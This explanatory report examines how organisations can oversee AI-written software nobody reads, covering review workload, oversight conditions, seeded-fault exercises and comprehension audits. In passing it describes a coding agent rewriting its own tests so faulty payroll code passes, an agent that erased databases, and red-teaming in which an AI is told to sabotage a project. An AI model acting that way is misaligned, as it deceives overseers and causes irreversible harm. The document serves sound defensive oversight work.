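# Human oversight of AI-written software when no one on the team can read the code

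## What oversight needs and what reading the code used to provide

Human oversight of software means finding out what a program does, asking why, and correcting it when it goes wrong. For most of the history of computing, the people who did this could read the program. Organisations now also run AI-written software, meaning software whose source code an AI system produced, wholly or mainly, from instructions in ordinary language. In some organisations, nobody reads that code.

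Such an organisation will usually still have an overseer on paper, such as a manager who approves each release. If she cannot tell a sound release from a faulty one, her approval is nominal oversight, meaning oversight that exists as a role, a signature or a procedure, whether or not it can detect or stop an error. Actual oversight requires people who can find consequential errors and have the power to correct them. Both can produce the same paperwork, so the records may not show which kind an organisation has.

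### Source code, tests, review and coding agents

Source code is the text of a program, written in a programming language such as Python. In a payroll program that pays one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 in a week, a few lines of source code compare the hours with 40, split them and multiply each part by its rate. Somebody who worked 44 hours at 20 euros an hour should get 40 × 20 + 4 × 30 = 920 euros. The amount on the payslip is the program's behaviour, which anyone can observe without reading those lines.

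A test is a small program that gives the software an input and compares the result with the expected one. For 44 hours at 20 euros an hour, for example, the expected result might be 920 euros. If the overtime rule is missing, the software returns 880 and the test fails. Programmers collect such tests and run them automatically whenever the code changes. Code review adds a human check, in which a second programmer reads a change before it joins the product and either accepts it or sends it back. Programmers call the proposed change a pull request, and they call accepting it merging.

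A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes it as a loop. A model proposes an action, such as editing a file. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the model submits the task or something else ends the run. An agent can therefore write the overtime rule, write the test for it, run both and report success before anyone has looked at either.

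Nobody has a firm figure for how much code AI now writes, partly because the best-known numbers come from companies that sell the tools. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the share at more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, warns that such claims are not always comparable, since some companies count new code and others count shipped code or AI-assisted work. An outside study published in *Science* in January 2026, cited by Fortune (2026), found a far lower share, with AI having written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers store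 and share code.

Pichai adds that engineers approved the AI-generated code at Google. They may well have read it carefully, but the figure only counts approvals, and an engineer can approve code after studying it for an hour or only glancing at it.

### Two ways to end up without a reader

On some teams, nobody has the skill to read the code. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice whose operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, used coding agents to build the platform the business runs on, including scheduling and payroll workflows. She could not have built it alone, and could not realistically have checked it by reading the source code line by line.

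A team that can read code may still not have time to read all of it. One practitioner, in an interview study that Ferris and Bonilla cite, reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents were introduced. A reviewer who spent forty hours on those changes would have between seven and fourteen seconds per line. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review has become a bottleneck. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a reasonable measure of a reviewer's workload because someone has to read the superfluous lines too.

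The growth seems to extend beyond AI companies. Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*.

A team that lacks the time to read all its code needs a different remedy from one that lacks the skill. The first can still read the two hundred lines that move money, and can inspect the code when something breaks. The second can do neither without outside help. But even skilled developers can struggle to oversee agent-written code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found that they had difficulty reviewing such code and sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee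 that it was correct. A programmer who has stopped reading the code is in much the same position, for that release, as a manager who can't read it.

### Audit, question, change

Oversight of a program comes down to three abilities, and reading the code served each of them differently.

Auditing software means establishing what it does, including in situations that have not yet come up. Suppose a person's pay depends on ten yes-or-no conditions: night shift, public holiday, probation and so on. These allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. An auditor who can only run the program must try them all, or trust that the untried ones behave like the tried ones. If she can read the code, she sees the ten conditions and how they combine, perhaps on a single page. She may also find things nobody would have thought to test for, such as an eleventh condition that no one requested, or a line that sends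 salary data to an outside address.

Questioning software means asking why it gave a particular result and getting an answer that can be checked. A programmer can trace a wrong payslip back to the line of code that caused it. The manager can ask the coding agent for the cause and get a fluent reply, but she can't check it against the code, so she can't tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Reading the code shows how a result comes about, but often not why anybody wanted it that way. The people who built the program knew why, and losing that knowledge is a separate problem for a team that delegates the building.

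A change to software should alter the intended behaviour and leave the rest as it was. If the law lowers the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 38, the number 40 may appear in five places in the code, and one of them may be the cap on a trainee's working week. Someone who can read the code can tell these apart before the change goes in. If no one can, the organisation may discover that the cap was changed by mistake only when a trainee's payslip is wrong. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that developers need to understand a project well enough to judge where an agent's change fits and what else it may affect.

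In each case the reader could examine the program itself and didn't have to rely on an account of it. Test results, summaries and monitoring screens are all accounts. They can be accurate, and they can cover far more than a tired reviewer can, and reviewers have always missed some errors. But anyone relying on an account also has to ask where it came from and how much it covers.

### The four conditions for effective oversight

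The three abilities belong to the organisation as a whole, but a person has to exercise them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) examine what that person needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, so they consider it effective when the person in charge can reliably do that. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The manager who approves payroll software she cannot read is a useful case for testing all four conditions.

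Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The manager has a button marked "reject". If pressing it keeps the release out of use, she has some causal power, but it is limited because she can block a faulty change and cannot repair it herself. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Rejecting a release would be a pseudo-option if the next automatic release overrode the rejection. It would still be a real option if it delayed payday, even though the delay makes it unattractive.

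Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make a decision. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions she has and what each would bring about. This is the manager's weakest point. She sees a request for approval, perhaps with a summary that the agent wrote, and has little to check it against. However, Sterz and colleagues say explicitly that the overseer's knowledge need not be perfect, and their definition does not specify where it must come from. They count expertise in the task itself as a help, as when an experienced physician recognises a system's wrong diagnosis. The manager knows overtime law, so she may spot a wrong payslip faster than the programmer who could have read the code, but she cannot spot an error that never reaches a payslip. Similarly, the operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case could try out a page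 and judge it, but she could not see whether a backup was usable.

Self-control, in this account, is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Approving unreadable code is arguably worse, since nothing on the screen holds the manager's attention. When a system works reliably, it also becomes rational to pay attention to something else, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. After dozens of uneventful approvals, the manager may be approving code out of habit.

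Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Overseers rarely lack such intentions out of ill will. More often, the organisation has given them conflicting incentives, as when a manager responsible for stopping faulty releases has a bonus that depends on the launch date. Accountability can make this worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may hold back if they expect to have no good explanation. A manager who cannot read code will seldom have a technical reason to give. She may only sense that the totals look odd, and unless her organisation accepts that as grounds for a halt, she will probably approve the release. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to prevent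 poor oversight by people with conflicting interests, though satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this account, a manager who signs off a faulty release without epistemic access is not morally responsible for it, though the law may hold her responsible. This is awkward for organisations that treat a signature as a safeguard. People seem to notice when they are in this position. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had such a choice.

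Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it a given setting requires, which plainly differs between a canteen menu and a payroll. The four conditions also rest on argument. An organisation can use them to decide where to look, but a manager who appears to meet all four may still miss an error, and only a trial with real or planted errors would reveal this.

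### How far the comparison with compilers holds

Programmers have given up reading code once before. A computer's processor runs machine code, long sequences of elementary instructions, and in the early years people wrote much of it by hand. In 1957 a team led by John Backus presented FORTRAN, a language close to ordinary formulas, with a compiler, a program that translates it into machine code. Today hardly any programmers read compiler output, and few people think this reckless. The same may not hold for leaving source code unread.

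Ferris and Bonilla trace what took the place of reading. In 1967 John McCarthy and James Painter published a proof that a small compiler for arithmetic was correct. By 1973 the United States National Bureau of Standards had issued conformance tests, sets of sample programs that showed whether a FORTRAN compiler kept to the standard. Translation validation, which followed in 1998, separately checks after each translation that the output means the same as the input, so nobody has to trust the compiler in general. In 2009 Xavier Leroy described a realistic compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, and from 2011 researchers looked for remaining faults by giving random programs to several compilers and comparing the results. Programmers trusted compilers before they had this assurance, since Leroy's compiler came fifty-two years after FORTRAN.

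All these methods depend on something that a request to a coding agent lacks. A programming language has a definition that fixes, with some exceptions, what each program means. One can therefore state what a correct compiler is. Write C(p) for the machine code that the compiler makes from program p. The compiler is correct if, for every program p and every input x,

result of running C(p) on x = result that the language definition gives for p on x.

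For a coding agent, the left side exists because one can run the code it wrote. The right side does not, because no definition settles what "pay overtime after 40 hours" means for an employee who worked 36 hours and took 8 hours of paid leave. At the rates above, she earns 920 euros if leave counts towards the threshold and 880 if it does not. A compiler would have needed the full rule, but the agent guesses the missing part, and either version runs without errors.

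Ferris and Bonilla name further differences between compilers and agents. A compiler reads one file and writes another, whereas an agent can make lasting changes to the systems it acts on; Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases. An agent may also alter its own tests, whereas no FORTRAN compiler could edit the government's test programs. An agent with access to the payroll tests can change the expected 920 to 880, after which the faulty program passes. Past success is also a weaker guide to an agent's future work. The same compiler, given the same program and settings, will normally produce the same translation, but an agent given the same request twice may write two different programs, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

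Translation validation is perhaps the closest model for AI-written software, because it checks each product separately and assumes nothing about the producer. But it needs a precise original to compare with. When programmers stopped reading machine code, they still read the source code it was compiled from, which determined what the machine would do. AI-written source code is produced from a request that leaves much of the software's behaviour unspecified. An organisation that wants the kind of assurance available for compilers has to write a separate specification of what the software must and must not do. It also has to keep the specification, and the tests based on it, where the agent cannot rewrite them.

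## Finding out whether the present oversight is real

Before an organisation adds to its present oversight, it should find out how much that oversight catches. The quickest check is to compare the amount of reading the work requires with the hours people have for it. After that, someone can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, go through the records of past approvals, and ask approvers to explain what they approved.

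### Hours needed and hours available

A reviewer who reads r lines of code an hour needs L / r hours to read a week's L changed lines once. The team mentioned earlier, whose weekly changes had grown to between 10,000 and 20,000 lines, would need 25 to 50 hours at 400 lines an hour. If three people can each spare five hours a week, they can read 15 × 400 = 6,000 lines, so between 40% and 70% of the changed lines go into use unread, even if nobody's attention slips.

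The rate of 400 lines an hour is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. It allows nine seconds a line, which is probably generous for a list of button labels and too little for a dense pay rule. At 200 lines an hour, the same team would need 50 to 100 hours. An organisation can measure its own rate by giving a reviewer several past changes of known length and timing how long she takes before she can say what each one does. Even an estimate based on a measured rate will be too low, because agents revise their changes and each revision needs review. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to review the whole change again after every correction, since the agent might have altered something elsewhere. A change sent back twice may therefore need three readings.

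If nobody on a team reads code, r is zero. The team should count the hours its domain experts have for trying out changes. These are the people who know the work the software does. If fifteen changes arrive in a week and a payroll clerk needs 40 minutes to try each one properly, trying them all takes ten hours, and a clerk who has two hours can try only three.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of that period, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of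 pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer wrote as many commented reviews as before, roughly three a month, but gave about twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have given most of the extra changes only an approval.

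A reviewer who approves silently may still have read the code carefully, and the company's own quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it. Three new models came out during the study, the last of them Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the logs do not record which model anyone used, so the results cannot be tied to a particular model. The results also predate the newest models, but a better model that produces even more code would hardly lighten the reviewers' load.

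Public code shows a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of its former level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Part of the fall could be harmless, because longer changes may not need proportionally more comments. About 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI use still got a human review throughout this period, so an organisation that tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed the decline. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone else.

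Vendor surveys give similar results but deserve little weight. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, most teams in a New Relic survey said they often release AI-generated code without checking it line by line. The article gives no sample size, and New Relic sells monitoring software, which almost all respondents endorsed.

### A seeded-fault exercise

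The capacity calculation estimates the most that reviewers can read, but not how much they notice. Measuring that requires knowing how many errors there were to find, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Programmers also plant errors to see whether their tests catch them, but here the purpose is to see whether the people who approve changes do.

The faults should be ones that reviewers are likely to miss, and the habits described in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers suggest what to plant. Besides relying on passing tests, the developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, skimmed summaries and names for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". The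 agent's plan can include double pay on public holidays while the code applies the normal rate. Other faults can go where no existing test reaches, in a dull file that nobody opens, or in a part of the software that the reviewer has never dealt with.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they concern agents that are more than a year old. Most of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the agents' tasks were mostly small. Because the study relies on what people said they did, it can't show how many errors their shortcuts let through. An organisation has to find that out for itself, which it can do in seven steps.

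1. Choose the faults. Twenty is a workable number for a first attempt. They should all matter to somebody, as a wrong payment or a leaked record does, and the organisation's own past incidents are a good source.

2. Make a safe copy of the software, with invented data and no connection to the bank, the mail server or the live database. Approving a change in the copy must not be able to release it anywhere else.

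3. Plant each fault in a separate change that otherwise looks ordinary. A team without a programmer will need an outside one for this. For every fault, the coordinator writes down a demonstration that anyone can repeat. For the missing overtime rule, it could be the earlier payslip of 880 euros that should have been 920. Without a demonstration, nobody can be sure that the fault is one.

4. Add about as many sound changes. Otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

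5. Send all the changes through the usual process, with the usual summaries, test reports and deadlines. The staff should know that an exercise will take place that quarter, but not in which week. In a small organisation they may notice anyway. The result will then probably be too favourable, because people look harder when they know that someone is testing them.

6. Record what each reviewer noticed, what she did about it and how long she took. Refusing a faulty change because of a spelling mistake doesn't count as finding the fault. The coordinator also checks that every refusal really kept the change out.

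7. Delete the copy, confirm that none of the faults has reached the live software, and go through the missed ones with the reviewers. The scores should stay out of performance reviews. Bodkin and colleagues set the same rule for their audits, partly because it gives people less reason to cheat.

Suppose the reviewers find 7 of the 20 faults. The detection rate is 35%, but twenty faults are a small sample, and the same reviewers might have found five or ten of another twenty. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For k faults found out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, Wilson's formula gives the limits

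(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With k = 7 and n = 20, the limits are about 18% and 57%. The result is therefore compatible with reviewers catching one fault in five or catching half, but it is strong evidence against their catching nearly all of them. Finding 28 of 80 faults would give the same rate and narrow the interval to between 25% and 46%. Even finding all 20 of 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 84%. The lower limit is the prudent figure to use when deciding how far to rely on the reviewers.

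The sound changes matter as much as the faulty ones because they show whether the reviewers can tell the two apart. If the reviewers rejected 7 of the 20 faulty changes and also 7 of 20 sound ones, they did no better than if they had rejected 35% of the changes at random.

The formula assumes that the faults are independent, which fails if ten of them are variations on the same overtime error. More importantly, the rate applies to planted faults, and those an agent makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Chan and colleagues that helps with this, in which an organisation examines the defects that reached its users and establishes how much human and automated review each had received. If human reviewers had passed a large share of them without objection, a high score in the exercise probably means that the planted faults were too easy to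 spot. Chan and colleagues also propose "oversight red-teaming", in which an AI system is told to sabotage a project and the organisation checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues read that proposal as mainly about automated safeguards, so it complements an exercise for human reviewers.

### Signs in the approval records

Records of past approvals go back months, whereas an exercise covers a few weeks at most. The records take little work to examine, but they are easier to misread. Entries from automated accounts have to be removed first, since they made up about 38% of the review entries at the company that He and colleagues studied.

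Approval times are informative only when compared with the size of the change. A manager who approves a 600-line change two minutes after opening it would have had to read five lines a second. If she approves it after two days, she may have read it closely or left it in her inbox. A quick approval can also be reasonable. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents examined went through faster on average than those from humans, yet those from four of the agents also attracted more comments. One explanation in the study is that agents' changes may be more limited in scope. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size. An organisation should therefore compare its approval times with its own measured reading rate and be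 wary of averages from elsewhere.

The share of changes that an approver refuses is just as ambiguous. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious fault and she catches 35% of these. She will refuse 3.5% of all changes, and the chance that she approves 40 in a row is 0.965<sup>40</sup>, or about 24%, so a run of that length means little. The chance of 200 approvals in a row is below one in a thousand, so after such a run either the agent hardly ever makes a serious mistake or the approver hardly ever notices one. The team can't tell which from the records, but can find out with the seeded-fault exercise.

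A steady rate of refusals also doesn't prove that people are reading carefully. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from about 9% to about 15% while human reviews with comments became much rarer. Authors abandon some changes, and automated reviewers stop others. A refusal is good evidence of human oversight only if a person gives a reason related to what the change does.

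An auditor can also check what the approver had in front of her. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about reviewing AI-authored pull requests. Respondents said their willingness to put effort into a review depended on whether the change had a limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests and a person who would answer for it afterwards. These answers describe what people say they would do, partly in invented scenarios, but an auditor can look for the same four things. If most of the approved changes had no named owner and no evidence except passing automatic tests, the approver had little to judge, however diligent she was.

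### Whether approvers can explain what they approved

An organisation can also ask its approvers directly what a change does. Bodkin and colleagues turn this into a formal procedure, the comprehension audit, which they designed for companies developing the most advanced AI systems. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, studies it and calls in the people responsible at short notice so that they can't cram. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they built it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use an AI assistant to find and display things but not to produce answers. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. If the group fails, any release that depends on the work stops until they have remedied the gap.

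A random sample is enough to detect widespread failure. If a fraction f of all approved changes would fail an audit, the chance that n audits turn up at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. A 99% chance takes 17 audits when a quarter of changes would fail, 44 when one in ten would, and 90 when one in twenty would. To find rarer failures, auditors have to pick changes that show warning signs, such as a suspiciously quick approval.

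Nobody has yet tried the method in practice, as its inventors acknowledge, and they leave adapting it for ordinary software companies to future research. A team without programmers would necessarily fail, because the method requires a thorough understanding of how the software is built. Such a team can still use the format if the questions are about what the software does. A payroll manager might be asked what will change on next month's payslips and for whom, what should stay the same, and how she would notice a mistake and restore the old version. The questioner has to know the right answers, which means trying out the change beforehand or paying someone to read the code.

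*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand their own program when an agent writes the code. In the experiment, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own program, with the code hidden except for the snippets under discussion.

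| Task in the comprehension test | Agent users, score | Chatbot users, score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that occur in the program | 70% | 79% |
| Tell their own code from an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would have scored 50% on the second task, so the agent users barely recognised the code they had just submitted. They could read the agent's edits before accepting them and received a summary of each round of work, but they still did worse than the students who wrote their own code. The seven who accepted edits file by file did better than the six who accepted them by simply typing the next request (78% against 62%), but the groups were small, and the seven had also scored higher on a programming quiz at the start.

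All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their game, for instance by adding a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did about 4 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Balepur and colleagues found two opposing effects. The agent users started from a program that worked better, which raised their result by about 18 points, but they understood it less well, which lowered their result by about 20. (A further difference of 6 or 7 points in their favour was not statistically significant.) When the researchers controlled for the quality of the starting program, the agent users did worse than the other students. An organisation in the same position could make its first few changes without trouble because the original code was good, and wrongly conclude that it was able to maintain that code.

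The experiment has limits. The participants were students working on a toy program, they had no reason to expect questions about it, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. A newer agent would probably write a better game, but it is unknown whether its users would understand the code any better. The comparison group also had AI help, so the study provides little evidence about working without it.

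The last row of the table, on predicting the effect of a change, is the most relevant to people who don't read code. Agent users did as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their program behaves even though they lose track of the code. If the second explanation is right, a manager who has never seen the code might pass an audit about behaviour. But the evidence for this is weak, because each student answered only three of these questions, all about a simple game.

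Skilled reviewers who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill that their reviews depend on. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later test without it, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010), and were not significantly faster. The lowest scores came from participants who had delegated the work to the AI. Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learn something new from a single task, not how well they understand a particular program, and they did not follow anyone over months of reviewing. Their experiment also predates the models of late 2026. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that last year's detection rate will last. A team that once found 14 of 20 planted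 faults should repeat the exercise after working with agents for a while, using new faults of similar difficulty.

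## Deciding which software may run without a human reader

Once an organisation knows how much its reviewers catch, it can decide which programs need a human reader. Few organisations could afford to have someone read every program, and some programs do so little harm when they fail that reading them would waste money. An organisation can decide most cases by asking how bad the worst plausible error would be, whether it could undo the error, whether anyone affected would notice, and whether there is an independent way to judge the result. The best time to answer these questions is before a coding agent starts work, while it is still easy to change what the program will be able to do.

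### Severity, reversibility, visibility and an independent check

The severity of an error depends more on what a program can access than on what it is for. A program that shows the weather in the lobby becomes dangerous if somebody gives it the password to the customer records because that was the quickest way to get it running. A manager who can't read code can still list everything the program can read, change, send or spend, and ask what would happen if it did the worst thing on the list.

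Whether an error is reversible depends on its effects, which remain after the faulty program is replaced. Restoring last week's version may take minutes, but it won't recover money sent to a stranger's account or make someone forget a medical record.

The people affected by an error often detect it first, provided they see the result, know what it should have been and have a reason to complain. An employee who gets 40 euros too little will probably complain, whereas one who gets 40 euros too much may keep quiet. For an error that repeats, the delay matters as much as the amount:

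total loss = loss per run × number of runs before somebody notices.

Suppose a payroll program underpays the pension of each of 200 employees by three euros a month. A clerk who spots the error on the first statement limits the loss to 600 euros. If nobody notices until an employee retires ten years later, the loss is 120 × 600 = 72,000 euros.

Checking a result requires some way to tell whether it is right. Programmers call this a test oracle, and it can be a person, a rule, an older system or a proof. The oracle has to be independent of the agent that wrote the program. If the agent misread an overtime rule, it will probably repeat the mistake in its own list of expected results, and the program's wrong results will then match the list.

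If the worst error the program could make is trivial, the answers to the other questions hardly matter. If it is serious, an independent check can replace a human reader, as long as it covers the errors that nobody would notice and those that nobody could undo. If no check covers those errors, the organisation can pay an outsider to read the code, remove the permissions that make the error serious, or decide not to use the program.

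### Four programs in one firm

Imagine a firm with 200 employees, none of whom reads code, that wants a coding agent to build four programs.

| | Meeting-room display | Payroll | Customer database | Applicant ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible error | Two teams in one room | Wages sent to the wrong accounts | Strangers read customers' records | Good applicants lose out because of sex or age |
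| Can the firm undo it? | Yes | Partly | No | Hardly ever |
| Would those affected notice? | At once | If underpaid | Usually not | No |
| Independent check | The calendar | Pay rules, old program, clerk | Only for the listed access rights | None for the ranking as a whole |
| Decision | Run it with restricted access | Run it with a clerk and payment limits | Have an outsider read the access rules | Do not deploy it |

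The display outside each meeting room shows the room's bookings, which it gets from the calendar. The easiest way to provide this data is through an account that can open and edit every employee's diary, but the program could then put "Redundancy talks, sales team" on a screen in the corridor or delete a week of appointments. The firm should instead give it an account that sees only the room and the start and end times, and that can't change anything. The calendar system has to enforce this limit, because a line in the display program that hides meeting titles would itself be code that nobody has read.

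Payroll software can do far more damage, but the firm has good ways to check its output. Law and contracts determine what each person should get, a clerk can work it out with a calculator, and the firm still has its old program. For three months, it can run both programs on the same data and have the clerk explain every difference, including those where the old program is wrong. If nobody went on parental leave in those months, the comparison doesn't test parental leave, so the clerk has to work through such cases by hand.

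The firm can also let the payroll program prepare the list of payments but not send it. A separate payment system can then reject any account number that the personnel office has not confirmed, and stop any payment run whose total is more than 5% above last month's. If wages come to 600,000 euros a month, a run can exceed the previous month's total by at most 30,000 euros. This limit would not catch 500 euros moved from one employee's pay to another's, which is one reason the clerk still has to check individual payslips. With these measures, the firm can run the payroll program without anyone reading its code, but it still needs someone who knows payroll.

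The customer database has access controls, which are rules about who may see or change which records. A computer can test these controls against a table of permitted combinations of job role, kind of record and action. With 12 roles, 40 kinds of record and four actions (view, change, delete and export), there are 12 × 40 × 4 = 1,920 combinations, and the computer can try them all. But data can still leak through a route that isn't in the table, such as a web address that the agent set up for its own tests and left open. The leak could go unnoticed, because everything would work normally for the staff and a stranger who found the address would be unlikely to report it.

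An outside reader is worth paying for with this kind of program, because the error is serious and gives no visible sign, but someone who reads the code can find it. At 200 lines an hour, reading 1,000 lines of access rules takes five hours, while reading a whole program of 60,000 lines would take 300. The firm should therefore tell the agent to keep the access rules in one place. The reader can then examine those rules and confirm that every route to the data passes through them, which requires searching the rest of the program but not studying all of it.

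A reading covers only the version the reader saw, so the firm has to hold back any later change that alters the access rules or opens a new route to the data until she has read it. Nobody at the firm can judge her report, but planting a fault, as in the exercise described earlier, would give some idea of how closely she reads. If repeated readings cost too much, the firm can buy an established database product to hold the records and enforce the access rules, and let the AI-written program request only the fields it displays. The firm can't read the vendor's code either, but other customers and security specialists will have tested it.

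The program that ranks job applicants has no adequate oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct. If 300 people apply and the firm invites the top 20, it never learns how the other 280 would have done the job. Those 280 don't see the ranking, so they can't tell whether it marks people down for career breaks, for instance, which would mostly affect mothers. Most will have taken other jobs before anyone could correct the error. Experienced recruiters can judge a single ranking, but they often disagree.

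An outside reader would help less here than with the database. She could find a rule that subtracts points for career gaps, but if the program sends each application to a trained AI model for scoring, she can't find the reasons for a score by reading the code. The firm could submit the same application under a man's and a woman's name and compare the scores. This may reveal one kind of unfairness, but it does not show that the ranking picks the right people, so the firm should not deploy the program as a ranker. Whether someone holds a licence can be checked, so the firm could use a narrower program that flags applications without a legally required one, provided a recruiter looks at each flagged application.

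These decisions hold only while the programs stay as they are. If somebody later asks the agent to let the display accept bookings, the display will need permission to change the calendar, and the firm will have to ask the four questions again.

### Sorting by consequences and sorting by ease of checking

A formal scheme of this kind exists for banks and other regulated firms. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes to sort every task given to a coding agent by four properties. Regulatory impact is "strategic" if a regulator requires human oversight of the function, as the Bank of Thailand does for credit approval. Customer proximity is direct, indirect or internal. The other two are reversibility, meaning whether the bank can withdraw the code without harm to customers, and the sensitivity of the data. Fixed rules then assign the task to one of three tiers:

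- In Tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code, and later authorises the release. Every strategic task belongs here, such as a change to the threshold for granting a loan.
- In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests alone, and a person approves the release. This covers code that customers use directly, such as a screen in a banking app, and code that serves them indirectly if it involves personal data or can't be undone.
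- In Tier 3, the change goes live automatically if it passes its tests, and monitoring follows. Adding a field to an internal log is an example.

Of the four programs, the rules put the display and payroll in Tier 3 and the customer database in Tier 2. The applicant ranking would be in Tier 1 if a regulator requires human oversight of it. Payroll falls in Tier 3 because employees are not customers, and the rules consider personal data and irreversibility only when the code serves customers indirectly. This placement contradicts Kang's description of Tier 3 as reserved for tasks that are low-risk in every respect, which payroll is not.

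The procedure also mishandles doubtful cases. Kang intends them to go to Tier 1, but the procedure checks for doubt only after it has sent all non-strategic code with direct customer contact to Tier 2. Such code therefore gets Tier 2 even when its regulatory status is unclear, while an equally unclear internal task gets Tier 1. This contradicts Kang's claim that raising a risk never lowers the tier. A bank using the scheme could fix this by checking for doubt first.

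Kang acknowledges that the evaluation is analytical and uses no data from real deployments. He estimates that the scheme preserves about 91% of the speed of coding without such oversight, based on a weighted average: 0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91.1%. The weights are guesses about the share of tasks in Tiers 3, 2 and 1, and the percentages are guesses about how fast work proceeds in each.

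The condition for moving to a lighter tier calls for particular caution. Kang requires at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies, a refusal rate below 5% and the consent of the compliance department. At the fault and detection rates in the earlier example of an approver's record, 20 releases in a row would still appear clean about 49% of the time. An approver who never refuses anything also meets the condition on refusals. Kang's triggers for a stricter tier are more useful. They include a security incident, a wider scope and a new link to a regulated function.

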